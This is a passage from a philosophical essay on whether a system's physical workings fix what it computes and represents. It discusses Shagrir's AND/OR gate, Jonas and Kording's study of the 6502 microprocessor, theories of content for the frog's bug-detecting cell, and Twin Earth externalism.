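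As a second example, suppose a sealed box takes in two voltages and puts out their sum, so that 2 volts and 3 volts produce 5 volts. If each voltage stands for its number of volts, the box has added 2 and 3. But if each voltage is the base-10 logarithm of the number it stands for, the inputs stand for 100 and 1,000, the output stands for 100,000, and the box has multiplied. A slide rule works this way, because its user multiplies two numbers by adding lengths along logarithmic scales.

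Fresco and colleagues reject the objection that the box only adds and that people can use this to multiply. They reply that accumulating voltages is not the same as adding numbers. The voltages accumulate whatever they stand for. So Rorty's observer, who knows exactly what multiplication is, could examine every part of the box and still not know whether it was multiplying.

The inspector must also decide which voltages to treat as the same. Oron Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, imagines a gate with three voltage levels, low, middle and high. Its output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and middle otherwise. The gate computes OR if we count middle and high together as 1, and AND if we count only high as 1. Agreeing in advance that higher voltages mean 1 would not settle which of the two it computes. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds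 of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that grouping physical states is a separate problem from interpreting them, although philosophers have usually treated the two as one.

A gate's physical behaviour still limits which functions it can be said to compute. The first three columns of the table describe how a physical object behaves, and experiments can refute that description. If the inspector has ruled out every function except AND and OR, she has learned a good deal. But Fresco and colleagues think she should keep looking, because "it computes one or the other" explains less than either hypothesis would, and there may be more evidence outside the gate.

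### Whether the rest of the machine settles it

Gates are normally parts of larger machines, and a machine's display may help us decide which reading of a gate is right. But if the gate's output lights a lamp when it is high, we still need to know what the lit lamp means. A light above a lavatory door could mean that the room is occupied or that it is free, and the people who use the lavatory know which. A pocket calculator is easier to interpret because its display shows numerals, and we learned what those mean before we opened the case.

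In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a gate inside a larger machine, an arm whose grasping surface has a pressure sensor on the left and another on the right. The gate's output is high when at least one input is high, which makes it the mirror image of the gate in the table. In one set-up, high voltages go with pressure, and the arm moves if either sensor or both detect it. We would explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. In the other set-up, low voltages go with pressure, and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it. We would then say that the gate computes AND, although the gate itself has not changed.

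Shagrir concludes that the content of the voltages, here pressure on one side or the other, determines which function the gate computes. Mark Sprevak also appeals to what a system represents to settle what it computes. Gualtiero Piccinini thinks we can settle this without content, by considering the gate's function in the larger mechanism and its causal relations to neighbouring parts.

Shagrir replies to Piccinini that the same ambiguity can affect the whole system. Suppose we swap the labels 1 and 0 for every voltage in a computer, including its inputs and outputs. Each AND becomes an OR and each OR becomes an AND, and the new description fits the machine as consistently as the old one. Looking at neighbouring gates doesn't help us choose between the descriptions, because we have reinterpreted those gates too. In *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation*, Fresco, Artiga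 and Wolf (2025) accept that the relevant functions may therefore extend into the environment. On their view, what a device is for can settle what it computes, without appealing to what its states represent.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan objects to Shagrir's use of content on different grounds. She argues that the outside facts that matter in the example are causal facts about how the sensors affect the voltages and how the gate responds. We may also say that a voltage represents pressure, but this does not explain why the arm moves. She adds that once we have specified how the gate behaves under different voltages, nothing indeterminate remains.

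Egan seems right that we can predict the arm's movements without mentioning representation. If pressure on the left raises a voltage, and a raised output moves the arm, we need only follow the causes. Her further claim holds only if the description includes the sensors and the arm. The gate's table of voltages is the same in both set-ups, so it cannot explain why OR is the useful description of one and AND of the other. Both she and Shagrir therefore rely on facts outside the gate to choose between the descriptions, but they disagree about whether those facts are about content.

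Joe Dewhurst would avoid the problem by identifying computations through physical properties such as specific voltages. An inspector could then be certain what the gate computes just by measuring it, but only because the answer would leave out whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate. Fresco and colleagues point out that, on this view, an electrical AND gate and one that runs on water pressure no longer compute the same function, and neither do two electrical AND gates that work at different voltages.

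If Shagrir is right, it is hard to work out a brain's contents from its computations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that what an internal state represents depends on which procedures it takes part in. If we need to know the content to identify the procedure, and the procedure to identify the content, we cannot establish one first and then derive the other. An inspector might still work out both together, as a codebreaker who knows neither the cipher nor the message can guess at both and see whether the results make sense. But the codebreaker uses what she knows about the language and the people who wrote the message, none of which is in the cipher text.

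With an artefact, we can also ask its designer. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that the designer's choices determine even whether a change in temperature counts as an input to the machine or as interference. He wrote that for a brain there is "no Designer to interview, no blueprint to consult".

Fresco and colleagues discuss a nerve cell in the locust that responds to objects approaching on a collision course and helps to trigger the insect's escape. At the point where signals merge in this cell, its behaviour fits both simple addition and multiplication done by adding logarithms, as the sealed box's did. Biologists have other evidence for choosing between these descriptions, but they have to look for it in the structures around that point. For example, evidence that earlier stages turned quantities into logarithms and a later stage turned the result back would favour multiplication.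 Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues have investigated the cell in this way. Their work suggests that someone who knows what multiplication is can look for it in a nervous system if she looks beyond the place where it is supposed to happen.

### Three games on one microprocessor

Geiger and colleagues ask what neuroscientists would still have to do if they could record neural activity in any detail and alter it at will. One remaining task would be to choose the variables in which to describe the system. Suppose a circuit checks whether its first two inputs match, whether its last two match, and whether those two answers agree. We can describe one inner variable as recording whether the last two inputs match. We can also replace that variable with one that records the circuit's final answer, since each can be calculated from the other and the remaining variables. Both descriptions are causally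 accurate, as long as we also translate what counts as changing one variable, so a complete record of causes and effects would not determine which to use.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, a processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's video game system. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing with acid, photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed its wiring. The resulting simulation gave Jonas and Kording unlimited access to the state of every wire and all 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches.

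The chip was useful because engineers already understood it. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes its internal state or exchanges signals with the outside. It keeps numbers in small stores called registers, and a unit built from simpler circuits, such as adders, does arithmetic on them. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead to this description. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours" and ran each for ten simulated seconds without a player.

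One method was to damage the chip, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do when part of its brain is missing. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and recorded whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others each stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. Damaging any of the rest, nearly half of the total, made no difference.

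The transistors belong to circuits that perform simple operations, such as adding, and a game fails without them if it depends on those operations. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from these results alone that there are *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors. Similarly, a typewriter without its Z key could not type "zebra" but could still type "horse", even though the key is not specific to zebras.

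They also looked for tuning, as neuroscientists do to find out what a cell responds to. They counted each time a transistor switched on as a "spike", like the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell, and compared its recent spike rate in *Space Invaders* with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some responded most at one level, as a cell in the visual system might. But the researchers knew from the chip's design that the five transistors whose results they showed had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the correlation arose because the chip was doing different things at different stages of the game.

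Another method tested for connections between regions of the chip by checking whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, a store for the results of arithmetic, but when the chip ran *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Such a method is hard to rely on when there is no circuit diagram to check its results against.

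The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors together to six patterns. One followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for reading from or writing to memory. Jonas and Kording found these matches by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew. So the chip's activity did carry the information, and people who knew what to look for could recognise it, but they still did not learn from it how the processor processes instructions.

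Someone who fully understood the hardware would still miss much of what a player sees. The same register might hold a number that gives an alien's position in one game and a barrel's in another. To find out which, they would need to know the program in memory and how it controls the screen.

### How far the comparison with brains goes

Jonas and Kording raise most of the obvious objections themselves. Nerve cells are noisier than transistors, come in hundreds of types, and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs. Brains work more slowly and do far more in parallel, and undamaged regions can sometimes take over from damaged ones. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. A method that fails on such a chip might therefore succeed on a brain.

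Jonas and Kording reply that several of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, it always does the same thing in the same conditions, and they could observe and alter every part. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks neuroscience needs only more data. It is less convincing about the difference in purpose. Engineers design a general-purpose processor so that the same circuits can serve any program, so it is an especially bad place to look for a part devoted to one game. Evolution may have given some brain regions narrower jobs. If so, when damage to a region removes a single ability, that is better evidence of the region's job than the loss of *Donkey Kong* was of a transistor's. Jonas and Kording allow that brain areas may be more specialised, but warn that careful studies have found very varied responses within single areas.

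The test was also narrow. The chip only started up each game, and whether it drew a first frame is a crude measure of what had gone wrong. Jonas and Kording agree that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip ran, for example by making it repeat one arithmetical operation. They doubt that neuroscientists can often do the equivalent, because even simple animal behaviour involves attention, several senses and much else. But neuroscientists can vary an animal's task and combine methods, and researchers who study trained networks can choose both the inputs and what to change inside the network.

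Better theories would also have helped. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained them. They would then have been in the position of Rorty's observer, who already knows what multiplication is when she looks into the brain. They could have used their knowledge of what an adder does to work out which pattern of voltages to look for. But they would still have needed evidence from outside the circuit to establish that the voltages stood for numbers and to determine which voltage stood for 1.

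## The frog's bug-detecting cell, a known response whose content is disputed

A frog's eye contains cells that respond to small moving objects. Frogs live largely on insects, so this response is no coincidence, unlike the match between a pixel's brightness and the activity of some transistors that Jonas and Kording recorded. Researchers know in some detail what makes the cells fire, but philosophers who accept the same description of the response disagree about what the firing represents. The frog has therefore become a standard test case for theories of content.

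### What makes the cell fire

Earlier physiologists had tested the fibres of the frog's optic nerve with small spots of light, and the usual assumption was that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the light that falls on it. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) tested the idea that the eye itself detects certain patterns. If it does, spots of light would be a poor test, so they showed frogs a much wider range of things, including some a frog would eat and some it would flee.

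The team opened a small flap of bone in a leopard frog's skull, either behind the eye, to reach the optic nerve, or over the tectum, the part of the brain where the nerve ends. They held the frog stretched out on a cork platform under a moist cloth, where it kept still, and recorded from single fibres with a metal electrode. They placed an aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across and grey on the inside, around the eye. They attached objects to small magnets on its inner surface and moved them with a larger magnet on the outside.

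Nearly all the fibres fell into four classes:

- Contrast detectors fire when a sharp edge enters a small patch of the visual field, and go on firing if it stops there.
- Convexity detectors fire when a small dark object with a curved or cornered edge enters their patch.
- Moving-edge detectors respond to any visible edge, but only while it moves.
- Dimming detectors respond when the light falls over a wide area.

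The team found the convexity detectors the most remarkable. A dark square too big for the patch produced no response if it entered straight side first, but a good response if it entered corner first. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect. The cells responded more to jerky movement than to smooth, and if an object stopped inside the patch, they kept firing until a moment of darkness switched them off. When the team waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, the cell did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

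Lettvin and his colleagues said they were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers", and many later writers call them bug detectors. The name fits the frog's behaviour, since a frog will leap at any small moving thing and will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. But the name goes beyond the team's rule elsewhere, which was to name the quality in a stimulus that excites a fibre most. By that rule, a convexity detector detects small dark objects that move against their background. Most such objects near a frog are bugs, but the fibres also responded to the objects in the experiment, which were attached to magnets.

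The team compared the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports them to a weather station in code. Someone who can see the same part of the sky can work out his code fairly easily. But if he sends the same word whenever he sees a certain tall, dark cloud, and these clouds bring thunderstorms, the word might mean the cloud or the storm. We can't resolve this kind of ambiguity in the frog's eye by asking what it meant, as we could with the man.

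### From the frog's retina to the toad's brain

In *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, a follow-up to their 1959 paper, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues described their account of how the shapes of retinal cells relate to the cells' responses as provisional. The account left out colour and shading.

In the early 1960s the German biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began experimenting on the common toad, which also hunts by sight. He found that toads treat a small bar as prey when it moves lengthwise, like a worm, but much less often when it moves broadside on. Some cells in the toad's retina are sensitive to the shape and movement of such objects, but the cells whose responses best match what the toad tries to eat are the T5(2) cells in the tectum. A neighbouring region also helps the toad tell prey from other things, and toads with surgical damage to that region snap at large objects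 they would normally avoid.

These findings make "bug detector" a misleading name for a cell in the eye, because recognising prey takes several stages. Even a T5(2) cell responds to more than one shape, though more strongly to some than to others. Wang and Arbib (1991) point out that neighbouring T5(2) cells cover overlapping parts of the visual field, so several of them may signal the same kind of object as it moves. But the question about content is much the same for a cell in the tectum as for one in the retina. Philosophers usually discuss a simplified frog, in which a single internal state responds to small dark moving things and makes the tongue shoot out.

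### A pellet flicked past the frog

Suppose someone flicks a small dark pellet past this frog. The cell fires, the tongue shoots out, and the frog swallows the pellet. Whether the cell misrepresented anything depends on what its firing means. The pellet is neither a fly nor food, so the cell is wrong whether its firing means "fly" or "food". The table therefore adds two more objects to distinguish these readings.

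| What passes the frog | If firing means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edible fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A pellet | wrong | wrong | correct |
| A poisonous fly | correct | wrong | correct |
| An edible beetle | wrong | correct | correct |

If the firing means "fly" or "food", the cell misrepresents the pellet, and the frog's snap is a sensible response to a false representation. If it means "small dark moving thing", the cell represents the pellet correctly. The frog has still swallowed something useless, but the problem is the snap, or surroundings where such things are no longer reliably food.

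Recording more from the cell would not help us choose a column, because all four objects can make it fire in the same way. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which discusses similar cells that respond to small targets, defines this difficulty as the indeterminacy problem. A theory of content has the problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense support only one. A defender of a theory can therefore argue that it does select one content, or deny that science and common sense support only one for an animal as simple as a frog.

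### Carrying information

Dretske's first account, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), was based on probability and did not mention evolution. He held that a signal carries the information that something is a fly only if, given the signal and the background conditions, the probability that it is a fly is 1. In a pond where every small dark moving thing is an edible fly, the cell's firing carries the information that there is a fly, that there is food and that there is a small dark moving thing. If a child starts flicking pellets into the pond, the firing no longer guarantees a fly, so it no longer carries the information that there is one. It still carries the information that there is something small, dark and moving, and that there is either a fly or a pellet.

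The cell's response to the pellet should count as an error, but the pellet instead changes what information the cell carries. Information in this sense, like the natural meaning of tree rings, cannot be false.

Dretske answered this by appealing to functions. A fuel gauge stuck at half full carries no information about the fuel, but its function is to indicate the level, so it misrepresents an empty tank. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* calls this the most popular way of accounting for error, on which a state can be in error only if it has the function of carrying information. Engineers give fuel gauges their functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most defenders of such accounts say that the function of an animal's part is whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for.

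It is unclear whether the frog's cell is supposed to indicate flies, food or small dark moving things, since its ancestors' cells indicated all three and selection may have favoured it for any of them. Dretske raised this problem himself, using some bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, and so away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to the surface. The magnets may then have misrepresented where the safe water is, or correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field.

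Dretske suggested that it is clearer what an animal's state represents when the animal can detect the same thing by several signs and can learn new ones. If a dog comes to recognise its owner by voice, smell and footsteps, it is more natural to say that its state represents the owner than that it represents a growing list of signs. This is plausible for the dog but does not help with our simplified frog, which has only one way of detecting flies.

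An inspector using Dretske's first account would have to find out what else moves in the pond. On his later account, she would also need to know why frogs evolved this cell, and even then she might not reach a single answer.

### What the tongue needs

In a theory of content first published in 1984, the American philosopher Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use a representation. She calls the part that makes the signal the producer and the part that acts on it the consumer. *Teleosemantics*, an essay on theories of this kind, illustrates the distinction with monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Running into a tree helps if a leopard is nearby, so the first call means that there is a leopard, whatever sight or smell prompted the caller.

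In the frog, the consumer includes the mechanism that controls the tongue. Snapping helped frogs survive in the past when they caught food, so on Millikan's account the firing means roughly that there is frog food at a certain place. That content is false when the frog snaps at a pellet, even though every cell in the frog has worked perfectly. This result appeals to anyone who thinks the frog has made a mistake.

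*How Frogs See the World* argues that we should judge theories of content by whether the contents they assign fit our best scientific explanations of what animals do, and that by this standard the account's content, "frog food", is wrong. Biologists explain why a frog snaps at a pellet and ignores a motionless fly by saying that the frog responds to small, dark, moving things. "Frog food" leaves out all three properties and adds being food, which the frog's eye cannot detect.

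Millikan can reply that how the frog finds food is a separate question from why acting on the signal has kept frogs alive. The frog finds food because its eye responds to size, darkness and movement, but acting on the signal has kept frogs alive because what they caught was usually food. Similarly, I may recognise my friend across a street by her red coat, though my thought is about her and not merely the coat. The reply shows that the means of recognition need not be part of the content, but it does not show that the frog's state is about food, since I can also recognise my friend without the coat.

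Paul Pietroski extended the objection with imaginary creatures called kimus. They climb hills at dusk because they are attracted to the red of the evening sun, which happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valleys. On an account like Millikan's, the state that makes a kimu climb represents something like the direction free of snorfs, although no living kimu has ever encountered a snorf. Many readers find it more natural to say that the kimus just see red.

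Shea, whose own account also favours the snorf-free direction, thinks we should give this reaction little weight. He suspects that we imagine the kimus consciously seeing red, and that without this assumption the answer is open. Stich, in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, complains more generally that philosophers test theories of content against intuitive counterexamples without first settling what such a theory is for. If the aim is to explain how animals survive, our intuitions about kimus are weak evidence.

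On Millikan's account, finding out what the cell's signal represents therefore requires tracing its effects on the tongue and stomach, as well as the history of how such signals helped the frog's ancestors eat and survive. A frog that formed by chance, with the same cells but no ancestors, would represent nothing on this account.

### What selection favoured the cell for responding to

Karen Neander also relied on natural selection, but asked which things the cell has the function of responding to. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander limited her account to low-level states that do not involve concepts, so it was not meant to cover a person's belief that there is a fly in the soup. Egan (2020) reports in *Content is pragmatic* that, on Neander's account, the firing of a toad's T5(2) cell means that there is a moving worm-like thing at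 a certain place. The corresponding content for the frog is something small, dark and moving.

On this account, the cell is right about the pellet, much as a smoke alarm is right to go off when someone burns toast. The householder calls it a false alarm because she bought the device to warn her of fires. An electrician would find nothing wrong with it, because its part in warning of fires is to respond to smoke, and there was smoke. Neander judged the cell as the electrician judges the alarm. She could accept that frogs have these cells because small dark moving things were usually food, and still say that the cell's own part in feeding is to respond to such things.

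This content fits the science well. It explains why the toad ignores food that does not look like a worm and snaps at an inedible worm-like dummy. It also allows for misrepresentation when something inside the animal goes wrong. For example, if brain damage makes a toad's T5(2) cells respond to a large object, the cells misrepresent that object as worm-like.

The cell responds to an object only because light from the object forms a pattern on the retina. Selection favoured responding to that pattern too, which makes it difficult to say why the content is the object rather than the pattern. Neander answered that the cell responds to the object by responding to the light, but does not respond to the light by responding to the object. On this view, the whole chain of events has the function of responding to the object.

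Shea's objection is harder to answer. He holds that a representation can be wrong even when no part of the animal has failed. Many biological functions depend on conditions outside the animal and can go unfulfilled because of them, as when a healthy frog catches a pellet. To explain why the frog goes hungry in a pond full of pellets, we have to mention food, and the content "small dark moving thing" doesn't mention it. Neander could answer that we can mention food in the explanation without including it in the cell's content. The disagreement is therefore partly about what content should help explain. Neander's contents better explain what the animal will snap at, while Millikan's better explain when snapping benefits it.

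In applying Neander's account, the inspector could work out much of the answer in the laboratory by testing which objects excite the cell in a healthy animal. But calling the animal healthy already assumes something about what the cell is meant to do. If she had only one toad and did not know it was brain-damaged, she might take its response to large objects to be normal.

### Catching food as a task

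Shea begins with what he calls a task function. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and does so for a suitable reason, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive, or a designer's intention. Catching food meets both conditions, since frogs catch it in many places and ancestors that did so left more offspring.

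The second part of the account is a relation that the system can exploit in performing its task, either a structural correspondence or a correlation. When the relation is a correlation, a state represents whichever condition plays what Shea calls an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs the task. The correlation between firing and small dark things helps to explain how frogs feed only if we add that small dark things tend to be nutritious. The correlation between firing and nutritious flying objects needs no such addition, so Shea concludes that the firing represents a nutritious flying object. Since different cells direct the tongue to different places, each also represents where the object is.

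On Shea's view, the firing can represent food that doesn't cause it. Suppose the cell responded to patches of light on the ground, and insects tended to land there a moment later. Shea would still say that the firing represents the location of prey.

Egan objects that "unmediated" does not mark a difference in the world. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all make the cell fire, and in its normal surroundings the frog exploits its connection with each equally. We prefer the explanation that mentions nutritious objects because it is simpler for us once we have decided to explain how the frog gets nutrients. If that preference determines the content, then content depends on theorists' interests, which Shea wanted to avoid.

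Shea replies that he relies on an objective notion of explanation that other sciences use too. He can also say that nobody had to choose getting nutrients as the thing to explain. A frog that became better at catching pellets would not have left more offspring. This is a good reason to give food a special place in explaining why frogs have the cell. It does not quite show that food is the content, because Neander could accept everything Shea says about selection and still give the cell the narrower job of responding to small dark moving things.

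Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains in the content of the frog's state, and he thinks a theory of content should leave it there, which is the second way out of the indeterminacy problem. He sees no reason to expect such a simple system to distinguish flying insects from nutritious flying objects. A more complicated animal may have several internal states whose contents have to fit together, which rules out more of the candidates.

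Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, accepts that Shea gives scientists a rigorous method for deciding which contents to assign, but doubts that he has shown the contents are real. He argues that they are by comparing explanations that mention content with explanations that trace one small cause after another. The latter explain poorly why a frog hunts, but other explanations describe an animal's behaviour on a larger scale without mentioning representation. If one of these worked as well as an explanation that mentions content, the usefulness of talking about content would not show that the frog's brain contains any.

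Shea's inspector would need to know what the frog reliably achieves, how its brain processes the signal, and which facts about the pond make this processing succeed. She would also need to know some of the frog's history, though this might be quite recent, because an individual animal's learning can be enough to give it a task function.

### The investigator's gloss

Egan thinks that trying to pick out the one correct candidate is "something of a fool's errand". Her list includes unusual candidates, such as "undetached fly part", because no natural relation between the cell and the world rules them out. On her pragmatic account, the investigator's purpose narrows the list. Someone investigating how the visual system works may say that the cell represents a small dark moving thing, because this concisely describes what the cell responds to. Someone who wants to explain how frogs feed may say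 that it represents food. Egan calls such a description a gloss. It helps readers see how the theory explains the ability they were curious about, but the explanation itself consists of facts about the cell, the rest of the frog and their surroundings.

Whether the cell has made an error then depends on the ability under discussion. If the topic is feeding, the cell has misrepresented the pellet, because the usual process has failed to get the frog any food. If the topic is how the frog detects movement, nothing has gone wrong.

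The linguist Noam Chomsky goes further and holds that there is no meaningful question about the content of a frog's representation of a fly, because the scientific theory of frog vision does not use the notion of content. Egan agrees that content is not part of the theory proper, but thinks Chomsky leaves out why scientists mention it. They set out to explain how an animal sees what is around it, and the gloss connects the theory to that question.

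Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that a view like this is stable. She argues that it threatens to collapse into a position it was meant to replace, such as eliminativism, which denies that there are any contents, or naturalism, which says that natural facts fix them. The frog's case illustrates how this might happen. If the frog's state has content only because scientists find it useful to assign it, then frogs represented nothing before there were scientists. But if facts about frogs make some glosses right and others wrong, perhaps those facts could have fixed the content without any scientist.

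Egan can reply that the cell, its connections with flies and its role in feeding were all there before anyone described them. She denies only that there was a further fact about which of those connections was the content. This is consistent, though for the frog it is close to eliminativism. It also doesn't explain the content of the scientist's own thoughts. The scientist's purposes are themselves about frogs and feeding, and they cannot get that content from another scientist's purposes without starting a regress. Egan's view is about the internal states that cognitive science describes, so she does not have to explain a scientist's thoughts in the same way, but they still need an explanation.

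If Egan is right about the frog, an inspector has no further fact about it to discover after learning what makes the cell fire, how the frog uses the signal and how this usually gets the frog food.

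## Twin Earth, and whether thinkers can read their own thoughts by looking inward

Unlike a frog, which cannot tell us whether its cell represents flies or food, a person can usually tell us what he is thinking about. From the 1970s onwards, several philosophers challenged the natural assumption that something in his head makes his thought a thought about water and not about gin. If that assumption were right, an inspector who examined his whole brain would have all the facts that fix the content, even if she still needed a key to work out what it was. The philosophers argued against it by imagining people who are alike inside but mean or think different things. But if content depends on a thinker's surroundings or history, it is hard to see how he could learn what he is thinking by looking inward.

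### Alike inside, different in content

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. He sets the story in 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his counterpart Twin Oscar may have the same feelings and say the same things to themselves about what they call "water". Putnam claims that Oscar's word nevertheless applies only to H2O and Twin Oscar's only to XYZ. If so, what goes on inside a speaker does not determine what his words apply to.

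The argument needs the premise that "water" already applied only to H2O in 1750, when nobody had heard of H2O. Putnam defends this premise by describing how we use such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around her call "water". Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take years of research. So an English speaker in 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have made a mistake, which later chemists could have corrected. Anyone who thinks that "water" in 1750 simply meant a clear, drinkable liquid will reject the premise.

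Oscar and Twin Oscar cannot be perfect physical duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water, but another of Putnam's examples avoids this difficulty. He admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are the same. His word "elm" still applies to elms, as it does for other English speakers. If a planet just like ours had the two words switched, his double there would mean beeches by "elm". An inspector who had examined both men would still need to find out how their neighbours used the word to know which tree each man meant.

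Putnam's conclusion was about words, and he still described Oscar and Twin Oscar as being in the same psychological state. In 1979 the American philosopher Tyler Burge argued that people who are alike inside can also differ in what they think. He described a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis and then comes to think it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagines the man with exactly the same bodily history in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. In that community, the same words would express a true belief. In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), Paul Boghossian calls the wider concept "tharthritis".

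This case does not require an imaginary liquid, and Burge thought that similar ones could be built around any concept that a person can use while partly misunderstanding it. An internalist might say that the man has a private concept in both communities and merely has the wrong word for it in the first. Burge answers that such people accept correction. The man concludes that he was mistaken about his illness, rather than telling his doctor that he meant something else by "arthritis".

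Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that an inspector who could see a thinker's mental images as well as his nerve cells still could not tell from the images' appearance alone what they were images of. He imagined an ant whose path in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no intention of drawing anyone, so most people would agree that it has not depicted him. Putnam then imagined people on a planet without trees who come across some spilt paint that happens to look like a tree. Their mental image of the paint might be exactly like our image of a tree, but it would not be an image of a tree.

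Wittgenstein had already remarked in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if God had looked into our minds, he would not have been able to see there whom we were speaking of. Suppose I say "He's late again" while picturing a face that would fit either of two identical twins. I may be speaking of Peter because someone has just asked me where Peter is. If God could also see my intention to speak of Peter, we would still have to explain what makes that intention concern Peter and not his brother, and we could not explain it by adding detail to the picture of the face.

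Donald Davidson added a case in which the surroundings are the same and only the past differs. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), he imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, called the Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson held that it does not recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that the sounds it makes mean nothing, because it never learned words through contact with the things they seem to name. He could not see how it had any thoughts. If he was right, an inspector could examine a brain and everything now around it and still be unable to tell whether its states had any content.

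Davidson's verdict is harder to accept than Putnam's. We can easily believe that Oscar and Twin Oscar are thinking about different liquids, but the Swampman would answer questions and find his way home as well as Davidson would have. Someone who thinks content should explain such successes has a reason to say that the Swampman's states have content. The case therefore supports the claim that history matters less strongly than Burge's case supports the claim that communities matter.

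### What internalists can keep

Most internalists accept that Oscar's word and Twin Oscar's apply to different liquids, but they hold that the two men's thoughts also share some content. Both men reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and a psychologist would explain this in the same way on either planet. The shared content used in that explanation is called narrow content. Gabriel Segal, as Bielecka (2017) reports in *Semantic Internalism Is a Mistake*, defines it as content that is fixed by the thinker's microscopic structure. This would also explain why we can think of a mountain of gold although none exists.

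Fodor once held that psychology should consider only the formal properties of internal symbols, roughly their shapes and structure. A mental process responds to a symbol's form and would run the same way if the symbol were false. Bielecka objects that form lets us tell symbols apart but gives us no reason to call any of them true or false of anything. If she is right, an inspector who recorded every symbol's form and causal role would have described the vehicles without finding their contents. Bielecka adds that Fodor later abandoned narrow content.

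Two-dimensional accounts, which the philosopher David Chalmers has developed most fully, try to give narrow content a truth condition. On these accounts, what a thought is about depends on which world the thinker turns out to live in. If Oscar and Twin Oscar each think "The lakes contain water", we can ask whether each thought is true of Earth's lakes and of Twin Earth's.

| | True of Earth's lakes? | True of Twin Earth's lakes? |
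|---|---|---|
| Oscar's thought, about H2O | yes | no |
| Twin Oscar's thought, about XYZ | no | yes |

The rows differ, as externalists say they should. But each man's thought is true of the lakes on his own planet, and Chalmers takes the shared narrow content from this diagonal. That content is true if the lakes around the thinker contain the clear, drinkable liquid he is used to, and false if they contain tar. This partly answers Bielecka, since the shared content can be true or false. However, "clear", "drinkable" and "lake" express contents too, and an externalist will ask whether those contents depend on the thinker's surroundings. For "elm", the shared content may be little more than "the tree that people around here call 'elm'".

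The American philosopher John Searle defended a related view. *Where After All Are the Meanings?* contrasts it with Putnam's and favours it as closer to what happens when we mean something. Searle holds that Oscar's thought contains a reference to his own experience. By "water", Oscar means roughly whatever has the same structure as the stuff that causes *this* experience. The condition is in his head, and it picks out H2O because H2O caused the experience.

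If Chalmers or Searle is right, an inspector with a suitable key could learn from Oscar's brain alone that he was thinking of a clear liquid in the lakes around him. She could also predict what he would drink, and what he would say if someone showed him tar. To learn that the liquid was H2O, she would have to test a sample from a lake, because the condition in Oscar's head does not specify the chemistry.

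Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, such as Terence Horgan and John Tienson, go further and hold that what an experience is like for its subject fixes at least one kind of content. When I seem to see a red ball, I represent something red and round just by having that experience, whether or not there is a ball. On this view, the Swampman would have thoughts if he were conscious, and people on the treeless planet who had our image of a tree would represent something with a trunk and branches, though not a tree as such. An inspector would still need to know how nerve cells correspond to experiences, and could establish this only with the help of people who told her what their experiences were like.

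### Looking inward

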